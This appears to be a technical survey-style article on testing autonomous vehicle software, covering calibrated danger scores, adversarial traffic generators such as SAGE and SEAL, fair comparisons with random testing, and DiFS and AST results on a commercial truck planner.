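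A danger score is calibrated if its values match the probability of failure, so that a tenth of the states with a score of 0.1 lead to failure. Most danger scores are not calibrated, because dangerous examples make up far too large a share of their training data. Du and Driggs-Campbell used equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. Waymo's team discarded all but a tiny fraction of the negative examples, and considered it numerically unstable to correct the scores for the true rate of failures. They avoided the problem by using the scores mainly to sort recordings into ten groups.

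If a team keeps every failure but only one in 1,000 harmless recordings, the odds of failure in the training data are 1,000 times too high. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, so the true odds are 1 to 1,000, or a probability of about 0.1%. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the true probability is about 0.9%. Both scores are far too high, but their order is correct, so a search that uses only the order is unaffected.

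The distortion does matter when the tester combines the score with the disturbance model to look for failures that are likely on the road. Suppose situation C has a score of 0.9 and occurs once in 1,000 trips, while situation D has a score of 0.5 and occurs three times in 1,000 trips. Multiplying score by frequency gives 0.9 for C and 1.5 for D, so D ranks first. With the true probabilities, however, C causes 8.9 failures per million trips and D causes only 3.0. The uncorrected score correctly ranks C as more dangerous, but multiplying it by frequency wrongly ranks D as the more common cause of failures on the road.

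## Generating adversarial traffic instead

Adversarial scenario generation creates new situations, whereas a danger score picks promising ones from those already in recordings or a simulator. The tester takes a recording of real traffic, usually one in which nothing went wrong, and changes the path of one road user, the adversary, to put the car under test in danger.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, write this as an optimisation problem:

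maximise J(S, δ; π) over δ, on the condition that τ + δ is a valid path

Here S is the recorded scene, τ is the path that the other road user took, δ is the change to that path, and π is the driving software. J measures the harm, for instance by how soon the two vehicles collide. J often includes a term for realism, but the definition doesn't require a disturbance model. If two changes both cause a crash, AST would select the more probable one, whereas an adversarial generator may select the one that causes the crash sooner.

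### Finding a harmful path

Some teams use reinforcement learning. *GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024) represents the adversary's whole path as a smooth curve with five control points. The program shifts the control points, runs the scenario, observes how the car under test responded, and shifts them again. Its reward drops by one for each attempt until the scenario meets a stated goal, such as a certain distance between the two vehicles. Nie and colleagues point out that an adversary trained against one vehicle may not challenge another, so the tester may have to retrain it for each new system.

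Trajectory optimisation needs no such training. It repeatedly calculates which small change to the path would bring the vehicles closer together, then makes that change. KING, a 2022 method, uses equations for how a car moves to do this. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) credits these equations with making the paths more physically plausible.

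Resampling starts with a motion model, a network trained on recordings to predict where a vehicle may go next. *CAT* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses the model to generate possible paths for the adversary, then picks the one most likely to lead to a collision with the car under test.

Guided diffusion uses a network that turns random noise into traffic by removing a little of the noise at a time. At each step, the program also nudges the traffic towards a collision. The nudges give the tester good control, but the many steps make the method slow.

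### Why harm and realism conflict

A program that only maximises collisions finds paths that no vehicle would drive. Nie and colleagues describe adversaries that spin on the spot or make impossibly sharp turns to reach the car. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) says the central challenge for both search and generative methods is to balance exposing failures with staying plausible.

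The usual remedy is to subtract penalties from the harm:

total = w₁ × harm − w₂ × unrealistic motion − w₃ × breaking the limits of the map

Map penalties lower an impossible path's score but don't rule the path out. Suppose a path through a building earns 8 points for causing an early crash and loses 5 in map penalties. Its total of 3 is still higher than the 0.5 points for a legal near miss.

The weights also fix the balance between extreme and plausible manoeuvres in advance. A tester may want extreme manoeuvres for a stress test but ones the car could plausibly meet for retraining, so they have to train a new generator for each purpose.

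### How SAGE separates the two

Nie and colleagues designed SAGE, short for Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generator, to solve both problems. It starts from DenseTNT, the same motion model that CAT uses, and adjusts it on 370 recordings from Waymo's public motion dataset:

1. For each recording, the model proposes 32 paths for the adversary.
2. A program marks a path as infeasible if the adversary would touch a road edge or hit a bystander's vehicle.
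3. It gives every feasible path a score, w₁ × harm − w₂ × unrealistic motion.
4. It forms up to eight pairs of paths. A feasible path always beats an infeasible one. Of two feasible paths, the higher-scoring one wins, provided that the scores differ by more than 0.2.
5. Training makes the winner of each pair more probable relative to the loser.

The harm from a collision at time t in a path of length T is 10 × (1 − t/T), so a crash two seconds into an eight-second path scores 7.5. Without a collision, the harm is exp(−0.2d), where d is the smallest distance in metres between the centres of the two vehicles, so a miss at 3 m scores 0.55. A crash in the last 0.4 seconds of the eight-second path therefore scores at most 0.5, less than this near miss.

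The realism penalty rises when the adversary accelerates or brakes at more than about 7 m/s², corners too hard, turns more than 180 degrees or rotates while almost stationary. The penalty does not account for how often drivers do any of these things.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation, a method that comes from the training of language models. The loss for a pair with winner w and loser l is

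−log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where π is the probability that the adjusted model gives a path, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ is the sigmoid function. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With SAGE's β of 0.05, the loss then falls only to 0.66. To reach 0.29, the winner's odds against the loser would have to rise about 3.5 billion times. A β this small does little to keep the adjusted model close to the probabilities it learned from real traffic.

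#### Blending two experts

The team trains two copies of the model this way. The adversarial expert learns from scores that give harm a weight of 0.9 and realism 0.1, and the realism expert learns from the opposite weights. To get anything in between, the tester averages the two networks' parameters θ:

θ = (1 − λ) × θ(realism) + λ × θ(adversarial)

With λ = 0.3, for example, every parameter is 70% of the realism expert's value plus 30% of the adversarial expert's. Without further training, the blended model proposes a set of paths, and the program picks the best one under the weights the tester chose.

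Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. Here both experts started from the same trained model, and the team argues that they stayed close enough for blends of the two to work well too. The team proves that blending is exactly optimal for any weight on harm from 0.1 to 0.9, but only for a simplified case where both rewards are quadratic with equal curvature. The experiments are better evidence. The collision rate rose smoothly as the weight on harm increased, and blended networks produced more realistic paths at a given level of harm than averages of the two experts' paths did. Averaging paths can fail when one expert passes a traffic island on the left and the other on the right, because the averaged path runs over the island.

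Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, get similar control from a single network. They give their adversary a number α as an input and reward it with sin α × (disruption caused) + cos α × (efficient driving), plus penalties. The tester can raise or lower α.

### Collisions and realism against rival methods

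Nie and colleagues compared SAGE with six other generators. One car under test simply repeated its recorded path, while the other was a program that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning and could react. The penalties come from the test with the recorded path:

| Generator | Collisions, recorded path | Collisions, learned driver | Unnatural behaviour | Line crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
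| Hand-written rule | 100% | 65.6% | 2.80 | 7.72 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 | 9.08 |
| AdvTrajOpt (trajectory optimisation) | 70.5% | 19.4% | 4.50 | 10.16 |
| SEAL | 63.9% | 31.4% | 3.02 | 11.61 |
| KING | 40.9% | 19.1% | 5.88 | 6.06 |
| GOOSE | 36.1% | 12.5% | 4.72 | 14.48 |
| SAGE, harm weight 0 | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, harm weight 0.5 | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, harm weight 1 | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 | 1.08 |

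A simple rule that steers the adversary into the car's future path caused the most collisions, but against the learned driver it often made the adversary move in physically absurd ways. At full strength, SAGE hit the learned driver about as often as CAT and SEAL did, with much lower penalties. The differences of two or three percentage points could be chance with 370 recordings.

The learned driver's collisions aren't all due to the attacks. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which presents a newer generator called ADV-0, a similar driver was already poor without any attack, crashing in 16.8% of the recordings. The rate rose to between 35% and 38% with CAT, SAGE and SEAL, and to 41% with ADV-0.

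SAGE does better on realism partly because it was trained to minimise the behaviour penalty. When the adversaries' overall speeds and accelerations were compared with those in the recordings, SAGE at full strength was further from real traffic than CAT on both. Its lead in line crossing is more convincing and seems to come from the hard condition. Without any map rule, the model learned to take off-road shortcuts. It did better with a weighted penalty, and with the hard condition nearly 90% of its paths were feasible. About one in ten were still infeasible because the condition applies to the training pairs and doesn't block bad paths after training.

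### Preferences from a formula and from people

A program calculates SAGE's "preferences" from a formula, without human judgments. This makes them easy to produce and consistent, but they don't reflect anything the formula leaves out. For example, a car that moves smoothly into the oncoming lane for no reason can score as realistic.

Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, asked people instead. They took 500 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and had a traffic model called CTG generate five continuations of each. People watched the five and picked the most realistic, or answered that none was realistic, in which case the real recording counted as the winner. A reward model r then learned from pairs of scenes with the loss

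−log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) )

This has the same form as SAGE's loss, but it trains a separate reward model that can help improve several traffic models. After the team adjusted CTG with it, the share of vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 27.1% to 5.4%. The share also fell for two other traffic models whose output the reward model had never seen, but by less, from 31.4% to 23% and from 39% to 22%.

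The small dataset limited the results. The reward model's accuracy soon levelled off and then varied more as the team added training examples, so they used a version trained on only 200. When they instructed CTG to steer vehicles to particular points, the vehicles' movements matched real driving less closely after the adjustment than before.

This kind of reward model would also need changes before it could guide a failure search. If people rate crashes as unrealistic, as the fall in collisions suggests, the model will steer traffic away from the crashes the tester wants to find. The tester could avoid this by showing people only the adversary's path until just before impact.

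### Choosing attacks with a learned score

*SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024), one of SAGE's rivals in the table, combines a generator with a learned score. It trains a network to predict two effects of an adversary's path before simulating it. One is how close the vehicles will come, expressed as exp(−d/8), where d is the smallest distance between them in metres. The other is how much the car under test will change its own path, for example by braking hard or swerving. The program adds the two predictions, averages them over the car's five most recent drives and picks the highest-scoring of 32 candidate paths. Just before the expected conflict, the adversary switches from this path to a policy that reacts to the car, using manoeuvres learned from runs that ended in crashes or near misses.

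The second prediction lets the search find problems short of a crash, but it may be too sensitive. It equals 1 − exp(−s/8), where s is the sum of the car's displacements over all time steps. With ten steps a second, an average shift of half a metre over eight seconds gives 0.99, so the score barely differs between a slight drift and an emergency stop. The network was also trained on the reactions of a simple rule-based driver, so its predictions may be wrong for a car that reacts differently.

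Stoler and colleagues found that SEAL's adversaries moved more like recorded drivers than CAT's and kept to the road better, while Nie and colleagues found that SEAL's adversaries crossed lines more often than CAT's. The two teams measured different things, and each found its own method the most realistic. A claim that one generator is more realistic than another therefore means little unless the reader knows how realism was measured.

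### Keeping the crash avoidable

A path can be smooth, legal and still leave the car no way out. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, therefore limit attacks to situations that some driver could survive. They define

V(s) = the minimum over all driving policies of the maximum over time of h

where h is negative while the car keeps a safe distance and positive when it gets too close. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one policy can keep the car safe from state s onwards. The set of all such states is called the largest feasible region. The team estimates V from recorded runs by several different driving programs, since one program's runs would show only what that program can escape. The adversary earns its reward for disruption only while the car is inside the region. If the car leaves it, the adversary earns its reward by helping the car get back in.

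At simulated intersections, the car under test crashed in 5% of runs with FREA, 37.5% with an adversary trained without the limit, and 76.7% with KING. But the limit reduced the measure of how often the car was in a hopeless position only from 35.6% to 31.1%, so most of the drop in crashes probably comes from gentler attacks. Gentler attacks are fine for producing near misses, but FREA may be too mild for a tester who wants crashes. Chen and colleagues also report that their estimate of the region is unstable because they had little data, and that their adversaries tend to break traffic rules.

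An avoidable crash can still be the adversary's fault. A skilled driver might avoid a car coming the wrong way down a street, but failing to avoid it doesn't break the RSS rules on responsibility. *ScenePilot* (2026) aims for scenarios just beyond the tested car's ability, where a crash is physically avoidable but the car's software can't avoid it.

### Why a realistic path can be improbable

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a realism limit to FREA's idea. Twice a second, a traffic model ranks 3,969 possible motions for the adversary by probability. From the top 20, the adversary takes the one that brings it closest to the car, as long as a crash remains avoidable.

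Each choice is plausible by itself, but the probabilities multiply. Suppose that the most probable motion always has a probability of 10% and the twentieth most probable has 1%. The adversary makes 16 choices over eight seconds. If it takes the twentieth motion every time, its path is 10¹⁶ times less probable than if it had always taken the most probable one.

Other realism limits also allow rare manoeuvres. *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing* (Dyro, Foutter and colleagues, 2024) changes a motion model's parameters until it predicts a collision, while avoiding changes that would quickly spoil its fit to real driving data. This limits how far the model may depart from the data, but not how rare the resulting manoeuvre may be. ADV-0's paths were less probable under the original motion model than CAT's, yet the two had similar realism penalties. Nie and colleagues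 describe their SAGE scenarios as "statistically rare".

Testers therefore can't use the collision rates in these experiments to estimate collision rates on the road. A SAGE adversary hits the car in 76% of recordings, so a harmful path exists in each of those, but the share of real drivers who would take such a path could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

### When to use which method

Adversarial generation suits a tester who wants to know how the car can be made to fail. It works well early in development, when any avoidable crash is worth studying, and for checking whether a repair withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it. A likelihood-weighted search such as AST is better for deciding which of several faults to repair first because it looks for the most probable failure, but it needs a disturbance model that the tester can trust. A learned danger score helps when there are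 far more recordings than the tester can simulate, since it indicates where to look.

Testers can also combine the methods, using a danger score to choose which recordings to attack with a generator. The original motion model assigns a probability to every path it proposes, so it can give a rough probability for each harmful one. These probabilities are least reliable for rare manoeuvres, but they would at least distinguish a careless cut-in from a freak event.

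For retraining the car, the most likely failure is too narrow a lesson. The car needs many different attacks, and it needs to be able to learn something from them. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that training on situations with no way out makes a car worse at ordinary driving. Stoler and colleagues tested this on 100 difficult recordings of real traffic, which they hadn't altered:

| Training | Reached its goal safely |
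|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 28% |
| With GOOSE attacks | 19% |
| With CAT attacks | 24% |
| With SEAL attacks | 38% |

Two of the three kinds of attack left the car worse off than no attacks. Even the best result is far below the 97% success rate of replaying the human drivers' recorded paths.

In Nie and colleagues' experiments, cars trained against the hand-written rule crashed in 33% of runs under SAGE's attacks, compared with 44% for cars trained on recorded traffic alone. But they also drove about a third more slowly and completed less of their routes. Training with SAGE cut the crash rate to 31% without slowing the car down. The team raised the share of training runs with attacks from a tenth at the start to nine tenths by the halfway point, and made the attacks more aggressive over time. When they tested cars against different attacks, cars trained against CAT did best against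 CAT, and cars trained against the rule did best against the rule. A developer should therefore test a retrained car against a generator it wasn't trained against, and on real recordings.

ADV-0 did well on that kind of test. It chooses attacks by how much they lower the car's training reward, so its targets include stalling and leaving the road as well as crashes, and change as the car improves. On difficult real recordings with traffic that reacted to the car, cars trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of runs, compared with 83% for cars trained with CAT and 90% for cars trained on recorded traffic alone.

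## Comparing the methods on equal terms

Most of the evidence for these search methods comes from the teams that developed them, and each team chose its own simulator, vehicle and definition of failure. A high failure count doesn't show that the search was worth the computing time. Random testing might have found as many failures in the same time, or the search might have found the same failure hundreds of times.

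### Counting the training runs

Suppose that a search needs B simulated runs for training, and that a share r of its later runs end in failure. A random run fails with probability p. The number of runs needed for n failures is then

guided search: B + n/r

random testing: n/p

If r is much larger than p, the two methods need the same number of runs when n is about B × p, the number of failures that random testing finds within the training budget. Suppose a search trains for 10,000 runs. If the software fails once in 100 runs, random testing finds about 100 failures in those 10,000 runs, so the search saves runs only if the tester wants more failures than that. If the software fails once in a million runs, random testing will probably find nothing in 10,000 runs, and the search does better if it finds even one failure. A search that seems useless on software that fails often can therefore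 still be worth using on software that rarely fails.

B has to include every simulated run the method depends on, even those used to record data or choose settings. When runs differ in length, or a large neural network takes time to choose each disturbance, equal hours on the same computer are a fairer budget than equal numbers of runs.

### Choosing what to compare with

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave random testing and five guided methods 12 hours each on the same hardware. Fuzz testing means running a program on large numbers of altered inputs. Here the inputs were routes, weather and the positions of other vehicles in CARLA, and the program was a driving agent called Roach. A crash meant a collision or a failure to arrive in time. It counted only if a second, more reliable driving program completed the same test, which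 excluded most impossible situations. The averages over five repetitions were as follows:

| Method | Tests | Crashes | Standard deviation of crashes | Kinds of crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 5% | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 55% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 68% | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 | 9% | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 42% | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 67% | 8.4 |

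Two of the five guided methods found fewer crashes than random testing. MDPFuzz found the most, but its crashes fell into only two groups of similar trajectories, compared with about six for random testing. A tester who wants to find a variety of faults, rather than the most crashes, might prefer G-Model.

The table also shows why one repetition is not enough. MDPFuzz's standard deviation is about 160 crashes, so its average over five repetitions is uncertain by about 72. Its lead over random testing is 134 crashes, less than twice that uncertainty. MDPFuzz had a much clearer lead on a simulated walking robot, but the driving result alone doesn't establish that it is better than random testing. Roach crashed in 6.6% of the random tests, a rate that also favoured random testing.

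Testers should also check that a learned score beats a simple heuristic such as distance, which needs no training. If the method adds disturbances at selected moments, they should compare it with the same number of disturbances at random moments. The ReMAV experiments lacked this control. *DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with random testing and a greedy strategy, and repeated each test 20 times. The reinforcement learning program caused more collisions than either. It did better with a reward based on the time left until a collision than with one based on distance or abrupt changes in acceleration. The trained program needed 10.57 seconds on average to cause a collision, but that figure excludes the time spent training 12 versions of it.

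Removing one part of a method at a time shows which parts help. *SafePlanner* (2026) replaced its scenario generator with random sampling in one test, and in another also removed its scoring. With both changes, the tool found four distinct bugs, compared with ten for the complete tool. Counting distinct bugs is more informative than counting crashes, because a hundred crashes may come from one bug.

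Some teams use random testing only as a preliminary check. In a pilot study for *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that two reinforcement learning methods clearly beat random search, and then left random search out of the main experiment. The pilot showed that the problem was hard enough to need a guided search.

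Even with equal budgets, crash counts can mislead. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) points out that randomly generated scenarios may differ in how natural they are, so two methods that find the same number of crashes may have tested quite different traffic. Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that most methods that aim for critical situations ignore what the tested vehicle can physically do, and so count crashes it could not have avoided as failures. A fair comparison therefore reports how many failures each method found, how likely they are, and how many were avoidable.

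### An advantage that disappeared

In 2023, Haq, Shin and Briand published MORLOT, a testing program based on reinforcement learning, and reported that it found more failures than random testing. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues reran the published code in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) and found no such advantage.

Each method tested TransFuser in CARLA on three routes: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. Each route had one vehicle in front and one pedestrian. At every step, the testing program chose one of 17 small changes, for example to the front vehicle's steering, the pedestrian's speed or the fog. The changes were meant to make TransFuser violate six requirements: stay in lane, avoid hitting vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, finish the route, and obey traffic rules. Each method ran 20 times on each route, with four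 hours per run, including learning time.

MORLOT's original advantage over random testing came from a setting that determined how the code detected violations. With the setting meant for MORLOT, the simulator's sensors wrote each violation to a file, and MORLOT read and deleted the file after every step. The code for random testing read the file only at the end of a run, so under this setting it registered only violations in the last step. Otherwise it relied on the distance between the centres of objects, which usually stays above zero even when two vehicles touch, so it missed collisions that random testing caused.

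Giamattei and colleagues ran random testing with both settings. The average numbers of violations were:

| Route | MORLOT | Random, correct setting | Random, MORLOT's setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT's setting was the default, and the results with it matched Haq and colleagues' published results. With the correct setting, MORLOT's threefold to fivefold lead disappeared, and the remaining differences in how many of the six requirements each method broke were not statistically significant.

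MORLOT did no better than chance because it had learned almost nothing. It kept a table with a row for every state it had encountered, and described each state by 19 numbers, such as positions and speeds. Two states that differed only in the last decimal place had separate rows. The table grew by nearly one row per step, so MORLOT almost never had stored experience of the state it was in. It also tried to violate whichever remaining requirement currently offered the highest reward. This was often the requirement not to hit a fixed object, which no method violated on any route.

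The team then replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that can treat similar states alike, and gave it the single goal of causing a collision with the vehicle in front. The new program caused about twice as many of these collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route. All three differences were statistically significant. The four hours again included learning, and the program did no better than random testing for about the first 50 minutes, while it was exploring.

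The reward explains the poor result on the left turn. It was higher the closer the two vehicles came, with a million points added for a collision. On the other two routes, steering the front vehicle to reduce the distance also drove it into roadside obstacles, leaving its tail sticking out into the lane, where TransFuser hit it. On the left turn, the program brought the vehicles closer together but rarely made them collide. Random changes mostly left the front vehicle going straight ahead into an obstacle at the start of the curve. The distance heuristic hurt the search here, although it had helped AST at the crosswalk.

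On all three routes, TransFuser crashed into a stopped vehicle that partly blocked its lane. The deep Q-network produced this failure more often on two routes, but random testing had already exposed the same fault.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

AST looks for the single most likely failure. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, developed a method called DiFS that tries to reproduce the whole failure distribution. It trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind guided diffusion, to generate sequences of disturbances instead of traffic. It also needs a robustness score, which falls as a run comes closer to failure. The smallest distance between two vehicles would do. The method then works as follows:

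1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them and record the robustness of each run.
2. Set a threshold that separates a fixed share of the runs, such as the worst 30%, from the rest.
3. Train the diffusion model on the sequences and their robustness, so that it can generate a sequence for a chosen level of robustness.
4. Generate new sequences for levels between the threshold and failure, and simulate them.
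5. Retrain the model on all runs so far that fall below the threshold, then lower the threshold to the worst 30% of the new runs.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until at least 30% of a batch ends in failure.

Each round starts from runs that came closer to failure than those in the previous round, so the method doesn't have to find a rare failure by chance. It uses the disturbance model only in step 1. After that, likely disturbances stay common only if the diffusion model has learned to reproduce them, and only as far as it has.

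Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with AST on five problems, using equal numbers of simulations and five random seeds. To find out what the true failures looked like, they first collected 1,000 failures per problem by random testing. For a simulated lunar lander this took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. They then measured coverage, the share of the true failures that have at least one generated failure close by:

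| Problem | AST: runs that fail | AST: coverage | DiFS: runs that fail | DiFS: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 91% | 3% | 67% | 88% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 41% | 0.2% | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, AST produced more failures per run than DiFS but reproduced almost none of their variety. DiFS also had better coverage than AST on the one driving problem, a car crossing a four-way intersection. That car failed in about one random run in 5,000, so random testing would find about 20 failures in the 100,000 runs that DiFS used for training. On the lander, the same number of random runs would produce an average of 0.06 failures, so DiFS needs to find only one failure to do better than random testing, even counting its training runs.

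### A trial on a commercial truck

Earlier driving tests of AST and DiFS used simple research software. Warner and colleagues, at Stanford University and Torc Robotics, tried both methods on a planner for commercial trucks. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. The disturbance is an error in the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position.

#### Noise from a specification

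Measuring the errors of real sensors is expensive, and the results apply to only one set of hardware. Warner and colleagues instead used a specification that sets the largest errors a sensor may have. The standard deviation of the error is 0.02x + 1 along the road and 0.00625y + 0.2 across it, where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in those directions. If these are in metres, a vehicle 50 m ahead and 3 m to the side has standard deviations of 2 m and 0.22 m. A sensor that meets the specification has errors no larger than these, so the truck should be at least as safe with it as in the simulation.

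This upper bound covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. The model draws a new error at every step, so errors to the left and right tend to cancel out. But a badly aligned sensor may place every vehicle half a metre too far to the left for a whole trip. It could cause far more collisions than the model predicts, even if its errors are usually small.

#### Collisions and costs

| | Random testing | AST | DiFS |
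|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training runs with a collision | – | 87.7% | 2.4% |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Evaluation runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Cost per collision, evaluation only | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Cost per collision, with training | – | $0.015 | $0.61 |

The costs are for renting one computer with a graphics processor at $1.20 an hour. Random testing cost about $31 and found no failures. The Intelligent Driver Model, the simple formula used as the driving software in the crosswalk tests, crashed in 40.1% of random runs, so the truck planner was a much harder test for the search methods.

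AST's failures also carried over to slightly different situations. When the team moved the cut-in 5 m closer or farther away, the trained program caused a collision in all 200 runs.

AST's budget should include the 4,500 runs the team used to try 15 combinations of settings, at 300 runs each. That brings its total to 5,800 runs, nearly three times as many as random testing. AST still outperforms random testing, but the tuning affects its comparison with DiFS. With a learning rate about three times the default or a sixth of it, AST caused collisions in only 3% of runs, about the same as DiFS. Warner and colleagues report no similar tuning of DiFS, which had only two rounds of training. Under Delecki and colleagues' stopping rule, training would have continued until 30% of a batch failed, so DiFS's 3.1% may be well below what it can achieve on this planner.

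#### What no failures in 2,000 runs means

A planner that fails with probability p gets through 2,000 random runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^2000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 3/2000 = 0.15%

Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free runs is a shortcut called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 2,000 runs without a failure, the planner could therefore still crash once in every 667 runs of this scenario. If it crashed once in 1,000 runs on average, a test of 2,000 runs would show no crashes about 14% of the time.

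The bound also gives a fair way to compare DiFS with random testing. At a collision rate of 0.15%, random testing would find about two collisions in 1,300 runs. DiFS found about 33 in the same number of runs, counting both training and evaluation.

#### Reading the log-probabilities

AST's average log-probability is 1,379 lower than that of DiFS, which suggests that AST relies on much less likely errors. The gap is equivalent to a factor of 10⁵⁹⁹ in probability, but that factor does not measure how much less often AST's failures would occur on the road.

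One reason is that the log-probability is a sum over all steps up to the collision, so longer runs usually have lower totals. With the other vehicle 50 m ahead and 3 m to the side, ordinary noise contributes about −2 per step. A total of −1,491 then corresponds to about 740 steps of ordinary noise, and −2,870 to about 1,430 steps. If both kinds of run lasted 740 steps, AST's errors would have to be about 1.7 times as large as ordinary ones to reach −2,870. That difference is substantial, but 10⁵⁹⁹ is a very misleading measure of it.

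The values are also densities of single sequences, so they don't measure the total probability of a collision. Suppose the sideways error is exactly one standard deviation to the left in each of 100 steps. This sequence has about the same density as a typical random one, because its errors are of typical size. But the average of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation one tenth that of a single error, so this sequence's average is ten standard deviations from zero, and random testing would almost never produce an average that far to the left. This may be why DiFS's collisions have log-probabilities similar to those of random runs, even though 2,000 random runs produced no collisions. To estimate how often the truck would crash, a tester has to add up the probability of all the sequences that lead to a collision.

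#### Which collisions the truck could have avoided

Warner and colleagues sorted the DiFS runs by two measures that use the gap d to the other vehicle and the closing speed v:

time to collision = d / v

required deceleration = v² / (2d)

The time to collision assumes that neither vehicle changes speed. The required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent contact. At a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time to collision is 1 s and the truck has to brake at 5 m/s². At a gap of 5 m and the same closing speed, the time to collision is 0.5 s and the truck has to brake at 10 m/s².

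The team counted a run as a near miss if the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds without a crash. They called a collision unavoidable if the required deceleration exceeded 7 m/s², the most the truck's brakes can deliver. Of the 300 DiFS runs, ten were near misses and nine ended in a collision. Four of the nine collisions were unavoidable by this measure, and the other five were planner failures.

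The four may also include planner failures. On average, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before impact, but the required deceleration passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. A truck closing at 10 m/s with 1.5 seconds left needs to brake at only 3.3 m/s². A collision that was unavoidable at the last moment may therefore have been easy to prevent two seconds earlier, if the sensor error had not hidden where the other vehicle was. The team applied these measures only to the DiFS runs, so it is unknown how many of AST's roughly 284 collisions were avoidable.

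#### Grouping the failures

Hundreds of collisions are of little use to a developer who has to examine them one at a time. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 AST collisions using principal component analysis, which finds the pattern along which the sequences of errors differ most, then the next most important pattern, and so on, so that a few numbers can describe each long sequence. Delecki and colleagues had used the same analysis on a simulated pendulum that fell over when random forces disturbed it. Each sequence consisted of 100 forces, but the first pattern was enough to separate the failures into two groups, according to which way the forces steadily pushed the pendulum.

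For the truck, the team sorted the collisions into three groups by their scores on the main patterns and converted the centre of each group back into a sequence of errors. Replaying these three sequences caused a collision in every scenario they tried. The patterns were strongest just before impact, so that is when accurate measurement matters most. The sideways errors were similar in all the collisions. The errors along the road varied more, and the first three patterns accounted for only 40% of their variation.

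The reconstructed sequences also showed a flaw in the search. The collision required errors to the left, but AST had first added unnecessary errors to the right. A developer who took the whole sequence as the cause would be partly misled.

All three groups come from one trained AST program, and such programs tend to find similar failures, so the groups may be variations of a single failure. The analysis also groups collisions by the shape of the sensor error, and the same error could trigger two different faults in the planner. DiFS would be a better source of varied failures, but its nine collisions are too few to group.

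## Estimating how often the failures would occur

On the same truck planner, AST caused collisions about 30 times as often as DiFS. These rates measure how often each search finds collisions, so a better search would raise them without making the truck any less safe. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) show how far such a rate can be from the real crash rate. When they trained the other vehicles on a simulated highway to provoke crashes, the car under test crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs. When the other vehicles behaved like recorded drivers, it crashed in 1.58 of every ten million runs, about 20,000 times less often.

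A list of failures doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out similar runs that would also have failed. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that people easily mistake the tiny probability densities of single failures found by adaptive stress testing (AST) for very low risk.

Some risk scores still include the failure rate of a search. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), from a project sponsored by the insurer Allstate, combines the failure rate from an AST search with crash severity and other measures. Such a score can help compare vehicles that went through the same search, but an insurer couldn't use it to predict the number of claims.

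### Reweighting the runs

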